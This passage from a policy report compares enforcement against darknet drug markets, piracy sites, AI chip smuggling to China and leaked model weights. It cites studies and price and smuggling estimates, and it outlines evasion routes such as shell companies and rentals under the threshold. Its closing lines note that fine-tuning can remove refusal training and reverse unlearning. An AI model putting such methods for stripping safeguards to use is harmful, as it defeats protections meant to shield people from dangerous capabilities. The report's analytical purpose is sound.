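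The next big closure was Operation Onymous in November 2014. Police from 17 countries arrested 17 people and shut several markets, including Silk Road 2, Cloud Nine and Hydra. Two other large markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed open. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni studied these five markets from January 2014 to March 2015, using pages that an independent researcher had saved. They identified 7,280 dealers and estimated sales from the number of feedback messages, since buyers usually leave one after each purchase.

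After the police operation, sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police hadn't touched, then rebounded to about twice their earlier level. The number of active dealers fell until December and was almost back to its October peak by March, although only two of the five markets were left. Trade had been growing fast before the operation and might have grown more without it. Still, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni conclude that the deterrent effect lasted only a month or two.

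Few dealers from the closed markets seem to have moved to the surviving ones. The table shows the share of dealers the researchers could still find selling on Agora or Evolution.

| Where dealers sold before the operation | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on markets that stayed open | 75% | 80% | 81% |
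| On both | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Some of the missing dealers may have quit. Others may have changed their names, joined smaller markets or gone back to selling in person. Agora and Evolution still attracted enough sellers to make up for the loss.

The risks-and-prices model predicts that dealers will charge more after seeing police arrest their competitors. Prices didn't rise, and if anything fell slightly. Perhaps the dealers who stayed thought their own risk was unchanged, or didn't want to lose customers. They could also have shipped weaker drugs or smaller amounts at the old price. The study tracked the advertised price of each listing, so it could not detect the kind of dilution that hid much of the heroin and fentanyl shortages.

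The saved pages were incomplete and some weeks were missing, so Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on broad trends instead of formal statistical tests. A larger study, *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, used almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. Its estimates suggest that the 2015 closure of Evolution, by then the largest market, removed more sellers than Onymous, a police operation across 17 countries. The number of sellers fell by an estimated 910 after Evolution closed and 627 after Onymous.

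### The covert takeover of Hansa

In 2017 Dutch police secretly took over the online drug market Hansa and ran it for 27 days. They switched off the encryption of private messages so they could read details such as buyers' street addresses. In early July, while the Dutch police were running Hansa, the FBI closed the much larger AlphaBay without announcing it, and many of its users moved to Hansa. About two weeks later the Dutch police shut Hansa too and revealed the operation.

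*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) studied how sellers reacted by examining all 220 who joined Dream Market, the new market leader, in July and August. Half had come from AlphaBay, 2 percent from Hansa and 8 percent from both. The other 40 percent had no traceable past. Of the 131 sellers with a known history, two-thirds had kept both their username and their encryption key, which buyers can use to recognize a seller on another market.

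After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, the number of sellers arriving from there stopped growing, while the number with no traceable past kept rising. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of these were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities because police might have linked them to real names. Starting again would lose them years of good feedback and most of their regular customers, whereas sellers can take their reputation to the next market after an ordinary closure.

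The evidence for this is weak. Hansa was small before AlphaBay closed, so few sellers were likely to come from it anyway. Some of the sellers with no known history may have been beginners, and the study doesn't say how many unknown sellers join in a normal month. Few sellers from the closed markets were traceable after Onymous either, which was an ordinary closure. The study also covers only about two months and doesn't measure sales. Meanwhile, Dream Market grew from about 10,000 users to almost 20,000 during 2017.

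Even so, reputation is a sensible target because it takes much longer to replace than a website. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni also suggest targeting trust between buyers and sellers, or the few dealers who make a large share of sales. After Onymous, buyers seem to have stuck more closely to dealers they trusted, so losing those dealers would be more disruptive.

Police have continued to carry out ordinary closures. In June 2025, European police shut Archetyp, an online drug market with more than half a million active users and 17,000 listings. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *An archetypal drug market* describes the operation, led by Germany's federal police, as the latest in a series of European strikes on large markets of this kind.

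### Megaupload and kino.to

Closing a site that stores pirated films is different from closing one that only helps people find them. Megaupload was the first kind, a "cyberlocker" where users could upload files and share links to them. It held about 25 million gigabytes of data. The US government shut it down in January 2012 and seized its servers, which also broke the links to its files on many other sites.

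Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, measured how online purchases and rentals of films from three major studios changed in 12 countries after Megaupload was shut down. In the month before the shutdown, Megaupload and its streaming site had reached fewer than 2 percent of internet users in the United States but 17 percent in Spain. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States, and they did. For each extra percentage point of earlier Megaupload use, purchases were about 2.5 to 3.3 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. The same comparison a year later showed no such pattern, so the result probably wasn't just a seasonal difference between the countries.

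Across the 12 countries, the studios' online film revenue was 6.5 to 8.5 percent higher over the 18 weeks after the shutdown. That is a good result for a studio, but it involved few of Megaupload's users. The sites had about 24 million visitors in the month before the shutdown, and the three studios gained 53,000 to 67,000 purchases and rentals a week, or roughly one for every 400 visitors. Other studios and cinemas may have gained too. Danaher and Smith don't know how long the gain lasted, and some of it may have come from other cyberlockers restricting sharing because their operators feared being shut down next.

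The German site kino.to mainly organized links to films stored on cyberlockers, with about ten alternative links for each film. Police closed it in June 2011, when it had 79 percent of the traffic to German pirate streaming sites. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) used browsing records to compare changes among 5,000 people in Germany with changes among 15,000 people in France, Italy and the United Kingdom, where almost nobody used kino.to.

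Former kino.to users cut their visits to pirate sites by 27 percent, far less than one would expect if they had not replaced their main site. Much of the recovery in visits came after the fifth week. Across all the Germans in the sample, visits to pirate sites fell by only 4.5 percent, with no detectable increase in the use of legal films.

News coverage of kino.to's closure encouraged piracy. Among people who had never used the site, those who read about the closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35 percent. The increase was concentrated among readers of articles that named other sites or said that viewers were unlikely to face legal trouble. Only about 100 people in the sample were in this group, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a report on a banned site could plausibly advertise piracy to its readers.

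The closure also left police with more targets. Within six months, an older rival and a new site each had about a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that viewers lost the equivalent of €1 million to €37 million a week in enjoyment, with no detectable gain in legal sales to offset it. The range is wide because it depends on guesses about how much viewers value pirated films they might never have paid for.

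The two cases may have differed because closing Megaupload removed files, which someone then had to upload again. Closing kino.to removed links, so a replacement could link to copies that were still online. But the studies measured different things in different countries, so other explanations are possible.

### Blocking one site or many

Governments can also order internet providers to block a site. The site and its files stay online, and people can get around the block by using another site, a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

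*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom. It compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, since a block should affect the first group more.

In 2012, British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular pirate site. Visits to it fell by 80 to 95 percent, but its users turned to other pirate sites and VPNs, with no lasting increase in their use of legal services. But after providers blocked 19 more sites in 2013, and again after they blocked another 53 in 2014, affected users visited paid streaming services more often. The increase in 2014 was 7 to 12 percent. Some users also seem to have taken out new subscriptions.

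Danaher and colleagues think the larger blocks worked because they left people with few alternatives. Someone who loses one site may already know another. If most of the familiar sites disappear together, finding a new one takes time and may mean risking malicious software, so a paid service becomes more attractive. Timing could also be part of the explanation. Netflix reached the United Kingdom only in January 2012, a few months before the first block, so people who lost a pirate site in 2014 had a better-established legal alternative.

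A 2024 working paper by Danaher and others found similar effects elsewhere, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. Visits to legal services rose by 8.1 percent after India blocked 380 sites in 2019, by 3.1 percent after it blocked 173 more in 2020, and by 5.2 percent after Brazil blocked 174 in 2021. In Brazil, though, visits to the remaining pirate sites also rose. These studies cover only a few months. TorrentFreak also mentions Italian research, covering more than two dozen sites, which found that the effects wore off.

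Much of the favorable evidence comes from a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has recently received about $1 million a year from the Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking. Danaher says the center guarantees researchers the right to publish whatever they find, and the team did publish its finding that the Pirate Bay block failed. More results from other groups would still be reassuring.

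### Casual and determined users

Success in the film studies meant that some people paid for films they might otherwise have pirated, not that the films became hard to find. The British figures for 2014 show how much piracy remained. The table gives average monthly visits per person to all pirate sites, blocked and unblocked, in the three months before the block and the three months after.

| Earlier monthly visits to the sites later blocked | People | Pirate visits, before → after | Legal streaming visits, before → after |
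|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 19,525 | 3.7 → 4.6 | 1.5 → 2.2 |
| 1–5 | 3,323 | 11.8 → 8.4 | 1.4 → 2.2 |
| 5–10 | 798 | 27.4 → 13.1 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| 10–50 | 852 | 67.2 → 28.5 | 2.6 → 3.1 |
| More than 50 | 122 | 263.9 → 77.7 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

The heaviest users of pirate sites cut back sharply and tripled their use of legal services, but they still visited pirate sites about 24 times as often as legal ones. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because people selected because they were unusually active for a few months tend to return to their normal habits.

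Whether someone is a casual user seems to depend more on whether they know another source, and how much trouble they will take to find one, than on how heavy their use was. The heaviest users changed their habits a great deal, perhaps because they had lost the most. In Germany, people who already used other pirate sites increased their visits to them more than those who had relied on kino.to alone. People who had relied on kino.to alone made about 2.6 percent more visits to cinema websites. Visits to cinema websites also rose among kino.to users who read about the closure, but Aguiar and colleagues found no increase in kino.to users' visits to legal streaming services or to Amazon's DVD pages. Casual users are those who take the easiest option left. The authorities did not remove every copy in any of these cases, and determined users keep looking.

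Repeatedly removing pirated copies may make them harder to find. Danaher and colleagues cite a study of pirated e-books in which a private company kept finding copies and got websites to remove them and search engines to drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15 percent. Action against the people who make the copies has a weaker record. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni cite earlier work that found no significant change in the number of active groups or files released after international police operations against groups that released pirated software, games and films.

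Removing model weights from one hosting site will probably achieve little while other sites offer the same file. Removing them from many sites at once could deter casual users for a time, but it is unlikely to stop a determined person, who needs to find only one copy.

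## AI chips: export controls, smuggling and black-market prices

Nobody can copy an AI chip the way they can copy a model's weights. Most advanced AI chips come from one American company, Nvidia, whose suppliers make them mainly in Taiwan. The chips are much like the ephedrine that the US government cut off in 1995, because few firms can make either, those firms are legal businesses, and large orders leave records.

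Chips are harder to control than ephedrine in other respects. A methamphetamine producer uses up ephedrine with each batch, but a smuggled chip keeps working for years. An AI developer can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so the chips never have to cross a border.

### US rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, sets the limits on chip sales and has changed them often. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI trends, on Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, and on Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

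| Date | Change in US rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits covering more chips |
| January 2025 | "AI Diffusion Rule", a plan for worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Lifted in July |
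| December 2025 | Permission to sell China the H200, under license |
| November 2026 | License requirement for renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five more countries |

The November 2026 rule also formally withdrew most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category it had created for model weights.

The H20 ban shows how quickly buyers could turn to smugglers. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100 chips, or 44,000 a quarter if the imports were spread over five quarters. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. Epoch AI counts these as about 44,000 H100-equivalents, so in about three months smugglers supplied roughly as much computing power as an average quarter of H20 imports. Some of these chips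 would have arrived without the ban, because smuggling was already under way.

When the United States lifted its ban on H20 exports in July, China restricted imports of the chip. Sales of the stronger H200 also stalled. Both governments had approved exports by April 2026, but *Prices of Nvidia’s B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reported that no H200s had shipped because they disagreed about the conditions of sale. Nvidia's first small shipments came around September, under tight controls, according to *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

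### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China legally bought or made about 1.2 million more, so the smuggled share could be anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

The estimate combines two methods. One of them counts chips as they leave legal supply chains. Epoch AI listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together describe about 157,000 missing or diverted chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form:

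total smuggled = amount reported × share that reached China ÷ share detected

Suppose 150,000 of the reported H100-equivalents reached China. The total smuggled there would be under 190,000 if investigators had detected 80 percent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had detected 25 percent, and 1.5 million if they had detected 10 percent.

Nobody knows the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, although one of its footnotes gives the upper end as 60. It based the rate partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25 percent of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33 percent are. It considered financial fraud a better guide than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. A company that has ordered thousands of servers has invoices for all of them,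 whereas police who seize a boatload of cocaine may learn little about the boats they missed.

Detection therefore threatens supply much less than a seizure would. Traffickers lose the cocaine that police seize, but a chip that investigators trace two years later is probably still running in a Chinese data center. Seizures have been small. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth S$16.7 million in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) described another seizure. Each was worth less than 1 percent of the value of the servers in the largest American smuggling case.

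Epoch AI's other method starts with the number of sellers in China. Reporters found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in July 2024 and nearly 100 online shops a month later. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, then added chips that buyers imported themselves. For example, 75 sellers each selling 1,600 chips a year would together sell 120,000. If sellers handled 82 percent of the trade, Epoch AI's median assumption, the total would be about 146,000.

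The count from supply chains gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the count from sellers gives 700,000. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but they aren't fully independent. Several cases appear in both, and the chips the Financial Times found on sale may include some from the largest indictment.

Other estimates are lower but compatible. The American security think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, extended the CNAS figure to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI got a higher total mainly by assuming that a larger share of the smuggled chips were newer, faster models. It also borrowed much of its seller model from CNAS, so the three estimates share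 some guesswork.

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total, including rented chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips would be a little under a quarter of that total. If Grunewald is right, Chinese companies were renting about as much computing power as they had smuggled, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from different dates.

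Evidence published since Epoch AI's report mostly points to more smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China have a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts.

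Trade records can mislead because countries count goods differently. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it sent the server, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's records. The trade category for servers also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Nanos and colleagues think many of the recorded servers are AI servers because shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

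### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of reported chip smuggling. The larger one involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and others with smuggling. The indictment alleges that they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that this company passed most of them on to China through brokers.

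The indictment says that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth went there. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. OBON is unlikely to have had room for them, but that doesn't prove where they went.

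The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia listed eight data center operators as visited, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the missing chips at other warehouses, but it hasn't published the count, and it has an obvious interest in showing that the chips weren't smuggled. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If all the missing chips are accounted for, Epoch AI's list of reported smuggling shrinks by about 40 percent. Epoch AI's model includes that possibility, with a range from none to many of the 50,000 missing chips reaching China.

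In a separate allegation, two people who know Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, told the technology news site The Information that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through other companies. Some of these may be Megaspeed's chips. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) describes similar findings by Bloomberg. If the 240,000 figure is right, this network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

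In many of the smaller cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than its business seems to need, and the supplier fills the order. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) found shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases. Prosecutors accuse another man of sending over $300 million worth of servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Popa, 2026, *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China*). The head of Aperia, a Singapore company that was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

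Some of the trade is small. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips, and *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found 56 restricted chips in six months of purchase records from Chinese universities and research institutes. But if most smuggled chips come through a few large companies, the trade is more like Australian heroin importing in 2000 than American cocaine dealing, and removing one company could cause a shortage.

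The legal risk also falls mostly on people outside China. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted American chips isn't illegal within China, so the last dealers in the chain, unlike cocaine dealers, don't need to charge much for the risk of prison.

### The price of a B300 server

In mid-2025, smuggled Nvidia servers cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States. Prices for the B300, an eight-chip server that was Nvidia's most powerful for most of the following year, form a more consistent series. Those for late 2025 and April 2026 come from Pan and colleagues, and those for June come from TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Financial Times reporting. The autumn figures come from *倒卖B300*, by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). The latest two come from Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*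 (2026) and 方's *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (2026).

| Date | Price in China | In US dollars | Multiple of US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan | over $1.2 million | over 2 |
| September 2026 | over 15 million yuan | over $2.2 million | over 4 |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 million yuan | over $2.5 million | over 4.5 |
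| Late November 2026 | – | up to $3.4 million | 5 to 6 |
| Early December 2026 | – | $3 million | about 5.5 |

The US price was about $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 from April. The yuan prices are converted at 6.8 to the dollar.

In late 2025, three years after the first controls, a buyer in China paid perhaps 20 percent extra for a new banned server, because smuggling had limited the controls' effect on prices. A year later, the same server cost five or six times the American price. No study has found that tougher enforcement against cocaine raised its price by nearly as much.

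The later prices call for some caution because they are mostly asking prices. Caijing's report follows a broker who went to Shenzhen in August to find B300s. He waited with 40 or 50 other people outside a hotel where he had heard an owner was staying, and everyone he asked was also a broker. The closest he came to a deal was with a seller who offered him one server on the condition that he order eight more for later delivery. After two months he had sold nothing. In a market full of brokers quoting one another's prices, the quoted prices can be very high even when there are few actual sales.

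Resellers in Shenzhen now say that B300s have sold out and that buyers must settle for older H200, H100 or even A100 chips. A week earlier, Ferreira said B300s were easy to find if you asked the right person. Both accounts could be true for different buyers. Chip dealers can't dilute their product as heroin dealers do, so scarcity has to show up as higher prices, longer searches or older hardware.

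### What pushed the price up

The price in China rose sharply after prosecutors charged the Supermicro co-founder in March 2026. All four industry sources who spoke to Pan and colleagues linked the increase to pressure on the black market, and the timing is consistent with this. The American price, a rough comparison, rose by 10 percent between late 2025 and April. The same rise in China would have added 0.4 million yuan to the price of a 4-million-yuan server, which instead reached 7 million, so something specific to China must explain most of the other 2.6 million.

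Enforcement changed in China, but so did demand for chips. Chinese models' share of worldwide AI use, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), rose from 5 percent in March 2025 to 32 percent in March 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Pan and colleagues cite. Some Chinese developers reported that use of their models had grown six- or sevenfold in a few months. Developers needed far more chips to serve their users, and would have bid up the price even if smugglers had brought in as many as before.

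Trade data suggest that demand caused much of the price increase. If a crackdown alone had raised the price, fewer chips should have reached China. Nanos and colleagues instead report that the average value of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia rose sharply in 2026, and put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for the year. Higher prices inflate that figure, so it doesn't show how many chips arrived, but it makes a collapse in supply hard to believe.

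China's own import limits also contributed to the scarcity. An H200 is weaker than a B300 but can do much of the same work, so a plentiful legal supply would have drawn buyers away from smugglers. China has received about 40,000 H200s, roughly a seventh of the number of chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025 alone. Washington allowed H200 sales, so US export controls don't account for all of the scarcity.

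Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. The spring increase is the best evidence that enforcement worked, because it came just after a large prosecution. The price then doubled again between June and October, and no single event explains that rise as clearly. Most of the increase came before the United States restricted rentals in November.

### Renting chips abroad

As smuggling became harder, Chinese companies used more chips in other countries. OODA Loop summarizes a 2025 Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who flew to Southeast Asia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on American chips there. People in the industry told the newspaper that US pressure on smuggling was one reason for doing this. Using chips abroad was generally legal as long as their owner was not a Chinese company or a subsidiary of one. Megaspeed, for instance, rented servers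 to Alibaba.

Remote use also makes it hard to tell whether a developer has broken the rules. Researchers have found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B300, in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). A developer could have trained those models on smuggled chips in China or on legally rented ones in Malaysia. According to financing documents that Moonshot AI disputes, the developer rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor.

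Nvidia began limiting overseas rentals before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company requires its cloud partners to get 51 percent of their business from customers from outside China. The new federal rule then took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on shipping chips to China.

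Exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips for each data center or group of linked data centers. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or stop. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also require a license, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

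As expected, the price of renting a B300 in China has risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November, while the US price fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. A worldwide change in demand would have pushed both prices in the same direction, so the rule probably caused at least some of the difference. But these figures cover only the first few weeks, and companies may have rushed to secure chips before the February deadline.

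The cost to legal businesses is already large. SemiAnalysis data, summarized in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), show $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have paused loans for data centers. Customers in those countries with no link to China may also have to wait.

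The rule could also send more chips to smugglers for a while. Data center operators who have lost Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their hardware. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports thousands of B300s on offer, and a Shenzhen vendor who also sells to Russians and Iranians. A Chinese company that can no longer rent a server in Malaysia might buy the same one on the black market.

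A company can also stay within the law by renting less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centers. Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese companies may also build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which would be a gap in a rule meant to keep China from using American computing power.

### Chinese chips

The most lasting response may be for Chinese companies to use chips made in China. In April 2026 Nvidia still had 55 percent of the Chinese AI chip market and the American company AMD had 4 percent, according to Pan and colleagues, who give no source for the figures. The other 41 percent belonged chiefly to Huawei and other Chinese makers.

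Switching chips has been difficult. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had to delay training a new model because it was using Huawei's chips, and that it still answered most users' requests on Western hardware. A developer who changes chips also has to rewrite software and may need more machines and electricity for the same work. According to Semafor, Nvidia's chief executive has argued that China has enough clean energy to make do with larger numbers of less efficient chips. His company wants permission to sell more to China, so he has a reason to play down what the controls achieve, but using more chips is a plausible way around them.

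By April 2026, big Chinese technology companies were rushing to buy Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested how well the chips could perform. Reuters has since reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have by using more efficient software or distilling stronger American models.

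The controls have probably sped up this change, although China wanted its own chip industry anyway. China's own limits on the H20 and H200 kept out competing chips that the United States was willing to let Nvidia sell. President Trump has said that the United States may allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once Nvidia has a newer generation. By then, Nvidia may have fewer customers there, and a future president who wants to cut China off from American chips will have less leverage.

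## Leaked and published weights: takedowns, use bans and safer releases

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so chip controls do little to stop someone who already has a copy of the weights. A developer or government can try to remove copies from the internet or forbid people to use them. A developer can also try to make the model less dangerous before publishing the weights.

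### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, offered a language model called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the complete model on the message board 4chan. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

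Meta responded with takedown requests. In a notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. Other users had copied the project, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 versions. The notice did not affect the BitTorrent link, which had by then been public for more than two weeks. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta that the leak had made LLaMA "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

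The takedowns may have deterred people who looked only on the obvious sites, as blocking did in the piracy studies, but nobody seems to have measured this. The takedowns didn't stop people from building on the model. On March 4 one user reported running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory (gHacks' *Brace for impact*), which a high-end gaming card could provide. Within weeks the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop. A Stanford team published Alpaca, a recipe for turning the smallest version into a helpful assistant for under $600. In July Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left it with little reason to keep trying to remove copies of the original.

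### Leaks since 2023

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model and said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch suggested that the user might credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal. Both Meta and Mistral had given copies of their models to outsiders, so securing their own servers would not have prevented the leaks.

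The closest thing to a confirmed theft of weights since then happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks said intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Investigators blamed a criminal group seeking money (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026). It's unclear whether the intruders got enough of any model to run it.

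Two other incidents in 2026 involved Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, but neither is known to have exposed weights. In March the company accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). In April a group reportedly gained access through an outside vendor to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had limited to 40 companies because of its hacking ability. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. Anthropic can still cut off this kind of access.

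No leading developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a finished frontier model. This is only partly reassuring, because a thief who wanted to use a model in secret would have no reason to publish it.

### What a copy of the weights is good for

Someone with a copy still needs enough memory to load it:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

The smallest LLaMA had 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, plus some working space for the program. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes and need 18 H100 chips to hold it in memory. Renting them at an illustrative $3 per chip per hour would cost $54 an hour. A small company could afford that, but it would probably have to use a commercial data center, where somebody might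 notice.

The need for chips becomes a smaller obstacle every year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Free programs now run compressed models on home computers. A chip shortage can therefore delay wide use of the newest and largest models, but it is unlikely to keep any particular level of ability scarce for long.

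A person planning serious harm needs more than a working model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A model may supply some of the knowledge and skill but not a laboratory, so the controls on physical materials that NTIA suggested could still work.

Safeguards are a weaker obstacle. Developers of closed models can screen what goes into a model and what comes out, but anyone running their own copy can switch those filters off. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. Users can undo that training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Some developers try to make a finished model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples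 can reverse this.

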